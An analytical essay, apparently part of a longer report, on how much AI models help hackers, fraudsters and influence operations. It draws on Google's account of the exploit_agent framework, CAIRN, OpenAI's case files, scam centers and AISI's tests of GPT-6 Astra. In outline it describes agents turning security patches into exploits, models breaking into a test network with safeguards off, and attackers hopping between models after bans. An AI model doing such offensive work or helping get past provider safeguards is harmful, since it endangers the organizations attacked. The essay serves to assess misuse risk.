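When a software maker releases a fix for a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong, then attack customers who have not yet installed the update. Security researchers call these flaws n-days. Exploit_agent automated this process for popular web software. Its agents watched for updates, compared the code, inferred the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that GTIG thinks attackers may find this more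 efficient than hunting for zero-days, because an update gives the model a limited amount of code to study.

The server also held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French media, entertainment and education websites. Some of that data may have been stolen with password-guessing tools that were also on the server, so it does not show how many organizations the system breached, and Google has not disclosed that number.

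In a more modest example, Google saw a threat actor use CAIRN to automate individual steps of an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. CAIRN is an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Another actor used a customized version of a similar tool, PentAGI, to scan organizations across Asia for weaknesses between late August and early October.

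Researchers outside Google have also observed CAIRN in use. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 control panels that their operators had left open to the internet and were probably using for malicious operations. The user enters a target and an objective, and the agents investigate the target and try to break in. This is skill uplift for users who could not have carried out those steps themselves. Many other exposed panels seemed to belong to legitimate testers, so finding CAIRN on a network does not by itself prove a crime.

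### How much people still did

Press accounts of exploit_agent disagree about the human role. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described an attack without a human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". But GTIG also said that the threat had reached "Stage 5". *Google* (Mancini, 2026), a story for The Hill, explains that stage as AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

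The two descriptions are consistent if "in the loop" means approving steps while the system runs. Somebody still had to set up exploit_agent, and a Russian comment in its configuration file showed where to enter the keys that connect it to commercial AI models. The operator presumably also chose which software to watch and which websites to attack. The agents could then go from an update to an attempted break-in without further instructions.

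Google's claim, as Otto quotes it, is narrower than his headline. It covers only finding and exploiting flaws, which Google had never before seen threat actors automate completely. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network and keeping access to it, which are later stages of an intrusion, but it is unclear whether the agents or a person ran them. The safest description is that a human prepared the system, AI handled everything from the update to the break-in, and the human may then have taken over.

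The human role was larger in the other cases. CAIRN's users choose each target and objective, and Anthropic's spies approved the major steps.

### Old flaws, exploited faster

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said attackers are mostly going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", Matthews reported. This is close to what Nimmo meant by "evolution, not revolution", and it fits most of the evidence. Exploit_agent, for example, attacks flaws that the software maker has already fixed, and human experts have studied updates for decades to find ways to attack such flaws.

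However, Hultquist's point supports the incremental thesis only if speed matters little, and it matters a great deal for known flaws. An organization that installs updates within two weeks is reasonably safe from attackers who need a month to write an exploit. If the attackers need only a day, the organization is exposed for most of those two weeks, even though neither its defenses nor their methods have changed.

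A case from late summer 2026 shows how quickly flaws can now be exploited once they are public. Attackers had already used two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before its maker could fix them. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, a criminal campaign that probably also relied on AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organizations. At one, the intruders gained control of the whole network within minutes.

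These tools have weaknesses. Otto writes that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the developers of the PHP programming language fixed two flaws on 21 October, but most were probably AI-generated and did not work. Unsupervised agents also leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. Google, which sells AI-based defenses against such attacks, expects both problems to shrink.

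Of these cases, exploit_agent comes closest to a novel capability. One skilled person can take apart an update and write an exploit, but a small group could hardly do so for every update to popular web software, day and night. Google has not published how many of exploit_agent's exploits worked or how many people ran it, so it is unclear whether it achieved this.

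## Can a provider's own cases support the general claim?

Google found exploit_agent through an exposed server, although some AI provider had probably been answering the system's requests. Anyone who generalizes from OpenAI's case files has to assume that providers catch most attacks of this kind or that such attacks are rare. This is premise 1, that the cases a provider sees are representative of serious misuse.

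### Which actors a provider catches

A provider has no case file on an attacker who disguises an account well or runs a downloaded model on a private computer. OpenAI's cases therefore probably overrepresent careless actors.

Safeguards distort the sample as well. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", so its investigators assessed only the help that got past those refusals. If that help added little, this may be because the safeguards worked, and an attacker using a model without safeguards might get much more.

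OpenAI loses sight of even the actors it catches when they leave its platform. In most of the Dark Clark cases, OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Dark Clark's local employees wrote some of that content, and other companies' models may have produced some of the rest.

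By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding actors who seemed to combine several models. It also discovered that the people behind A2Z, a network of commenting accounts it had exposed a year earlier, ran an operation that Anthropic had since caught using Claude, so each company had seen part of the same actor's work. In an email quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI*, Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of the deepfake-detection company Resemble.ai, pointed to actors "hopping between models when they get banned." He was arguing for more of what his company sells, but the A2Z case fits his description.

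A case OpenAI published in February 2026 shows how much of an operation a provider can miss. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The proposed plan included hostile comments, emails to politicians from fake foreign residents, and an effort to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

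Other reports from this user described "cyber special operations" on a far larger scale, with 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics. In one episode, operators reportedly posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a Chinese dissident. The user also wrote that teams in the province had experimented with Chinese models they ran themselves, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI matched some of the user's claims to public posts but could not confirm which models the teams had used.

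This user got little more than copy-editing from ChatGPT. If the reports are accurate, most of the operation's AI work ran on Chinese computers, and OpenAI learned of it only because the user asked ChatGPT to improve the writing in a report.

That doesn't mean OpenAI missed a breakthrough. The anti-Takaichi videos it found on YouTube had single-digit views. The user's own figures showed that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms drew over 300 shares or comments. The harassment of individual dissidents may have worked better. The user claimed that some had posted less or given up, but OpenAI could not check most of this.

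One good reply to the charge that OpenAI's sample is skewed is that outsiders check its work. The security firms Trellix, Proofpoint and Volexity had described hacking campaigns that overlapped with OpenAI's October 2025 cases. In the China-linked phishing case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. For influence operations, VIGINUM's research led OpenAI to correct its rating of Stop News. But these checks apply to actors OpenAI has already found. Also, a security firm that recovers malware from a victim usually can't tell how much of it a model wrote.

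The other reply is that OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and presumably prefers the interesting ones. If the models gave only modest help even in those, the unpublished cases are unlikely to be more alarming. This inference is reasonable for the accounts OpenAI closed, but it doesn't extend to attackers it never noticed.

### Old findings and new models

Even a representative set of cases from 2024 and 2025 would be evidence only about the models of those years. OpenAI last drew a general conclusion about hackers almost a year before it announced GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating. Tests of that model and its successor gave very different results from the early tests of GPT-4.

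The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help.

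Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its networks before.

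OpenAI had already reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, the company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. A model qualifies in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

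In one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another, it built a series of exploits that let a file opened in a hardened browser run commands on the computer itself.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, was somewhat more reserved. It found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have set different standards for "hardened".

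OpenAI first used the word "incremental" for its tests of GPT-4. If those tests were evidence that AI added little, the 2026 tests are evidence that newer models can add a great deal.

AISI's results don't show that criminals already get this much help, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal using ChatGPT has to get past refusals and monitoring, and may lose the account. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of those requests, although OpenAI has other filters behind the model. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first.

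Testing a model without safeguards shows roughly what it could do for an attacker with full use of it. Case files show only what some attackers were caught doing, so they give a minimum for misuse. The two kinds of evidence agreed in 2024. By December 2026 they differed widely, and the case files could no longer show how much a model could help an attacker.

### Public information and private skill

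AI help is more than an efficiency gain for anyone who can't apply public information on their own, such as the beginner who needs a chatbot to build a password stealer. Premise 3, that help someone could have found in public is only an efficiency gain, is therefore wrong for these people.

In October 2025, OpenAI described a less technical case, in which scammers, very likely in Nigeria, asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on using social media ads to reach wealthy people in Latin America. They also pointed it to a platform's terms of service and asked whether their proposed ads complied. Anyone can read those terms, but a fraudster who doesn't understand them well gets more help from a model that applies them to a particular ad.

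Language help is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether one measures the worker's skill or the organization's. Scammers in the February 2026 operation "False Witness" posed as American lawyers and offered to recover money their targets had lost to earlier scams. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. A worker who could not write to an American in English gained a skill, but the organization may already have been able to hire people who could, in which case it saved money on staff.

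OpenAI can reply that many of the hackers in its reports were already competent, so "efficiency" is usually the right word for the help they got. Even a beginner might gain less than it seems, because criminals can buy ready-made malware instead of learning to write it.

This reply works for many individual cases, but it doesn't support the general premise. The people who matter for skill uplift are those who would not have become attackers without AI, and they are the least likely to appear in reports that often begin with a tip about a known group. A fair test would give beginners the same task, some with a search engine and some with a current model, and compare how many in each group finish.

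### When speed matters

Premise 4 says that efficiency gains change the threat only modestly. Whether that is true depends on what was holding the attackers back.

Suppose a crew of fraudsters has 1,000 working hours. Each tailored message takes 2 hours to research and write, and 1% of messages succeed, so the crew sends 500 messages and defrauds 5 people. With AI, a message takes 6 minutes, so the crew sends 10,000 and defrauds 100 people. The crew uses no new technique and its messages are no more persuasive, but it defrauds twenty times as many people.

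Now suppose the crew can process only 10 victims, because someone has to talk to each one for weeks and move the money. The number of victims rises from 5 to 10, and the gain is just twofold. In general:

victims = the smaller of (a) the number the crew can process and (b) success rate × hours ÷ hours per message

If the crew uses AI only for writing, it speeds up only (b). Even then, the limit of 10 is less reassuring than it looks. The crew needs only 100 hours to find 10 victims, so it can spend the other 900 on something else. It can also use all the hours to find 100 candidates and pick the 10 richest. Automating some conversations may raise the limit too.

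Real scam centers seem to be doing some of this. One center, which OpenAI believed was in Myanmar, used ChatGPT for its fraudulent messages and to organize schedules, assign desks and dormitories, and manage accounts. Another group, likely in Cambodia, sent bulk text messages inviting Americans to WhatsApp groups. New members saw a lively discussion between an "investment expert" and several satisfied investors. The scammers had invented all of these people and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block. OpenAI concluded that all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI primarily for "scaling and efficiency".

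In February 2026 OpenAI described a scam center that had automated part of its contact with victims. "Date Bait", which very likely operated from Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist handled the first conversation. Targets then moved to Telegram, where human scammers using ChatGPT worked alongside automated messages, and a "mentor" pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers' records suggested they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and nobody has published what a similar center earned per worker before it had AI.

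OpenAI thinks a scam's success depends heavily on distribution, such as well-targeted ads, however much AI the scam uses. This is plausible, and it would limit what faster writing can achieve. But an efficient scam center can also afford more ads. Scam centers were still active in 2026. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported on bans linked to romance, investment and fake-police fraud in Poipet, Cambodia.

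OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This benefits the people who check. As a measure of net harm, however, the estimate gives a scam message sent to thousands of phones the same weight as one recipient's question about it.

For hacking, statistics on software flaws give a rough indication of whether speed matters. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reported the main figures:

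| Google's measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August) |
| Flaws exploited per month | 10.5 (2025 average) | 18 (average to August) |
| Zero-days exploited per month | 8 (2025 average) | 11 (average to August) |

Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 exploited n-days (already known flaws) a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, nearly three times as many. Jonathan Greig of The Record reported that Google attributed the increase in exploitation to rapid attacks with dangerous exploits rather than "a flood of new zero-days". Google's analysts raised the possibility that attackers were using AI to study software fixes.

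In one of Google's examples, an AI agent built by the security company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week. AI helped these attackers whether or not they used it themselves, because a defender's agent had found the flaw they exploited. A provider's list of banned accounts would not include that effect.

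Data from another company, VulnCheck, are less alarming. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found evidence of real attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI tools had discovered, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for flaws overall. This figure doesn't measure attackers' use of AI, since they can also use it to exploit flaws that people found. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* challenges Google's account more directly. It found that early exploitation was "holding steady rather than accelerating", with roughly 200 flaws attacked within 31 days of publication. If AI were already making most attackers much faster, that number should have risen.

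The companies count exploited flaws differently, and VulnCheck's figures end in June, before Google's count of exploited zero-days jumped to 22 in August. Premise 4 is therefore unproven for hacking as a whole. It is probably false for large-scale fraud wherever writing and translation were what limited the scammers.

### Who benefits from each conclusion

OpenAI sells the models whose effects it is judging, and a finding that they add little to crime suits a company that wants to avoid strict regulation. Its October 2025 report opens by citing its own submission on the US government's AI Action Plan and calling for "democratic AI" under "common-sense rules". The cases may be accurate, but OpenAI also uses them to make a political argument.

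The "Critical" rating is harder to explain as self-interest, because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and it publicly accepted that the model could be dangerous. But admitting that a model is a powerful hacking tool can also be good advertising, especially for a company planning to offer those abilities to defenders.

Google has interests on both sides because it sells both Gemini and security services. Its web page of vulnerability statistics invites readers to contact its sales team and request a demonstration. VulnCheck sells data about exploited flaws, so its advice that defenders need "real data, not headlines" also promotes its product. AISI sells nothing, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test an unreleased model with the safeguards off.

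Nearly everyone with good data has something to sell, so the most persuasive statements are those that don't help the seller. Examples include OpenAI's repeated admissions that it can't see what happens off its platform, and Google's description of attacks on AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator rather than an established trend.
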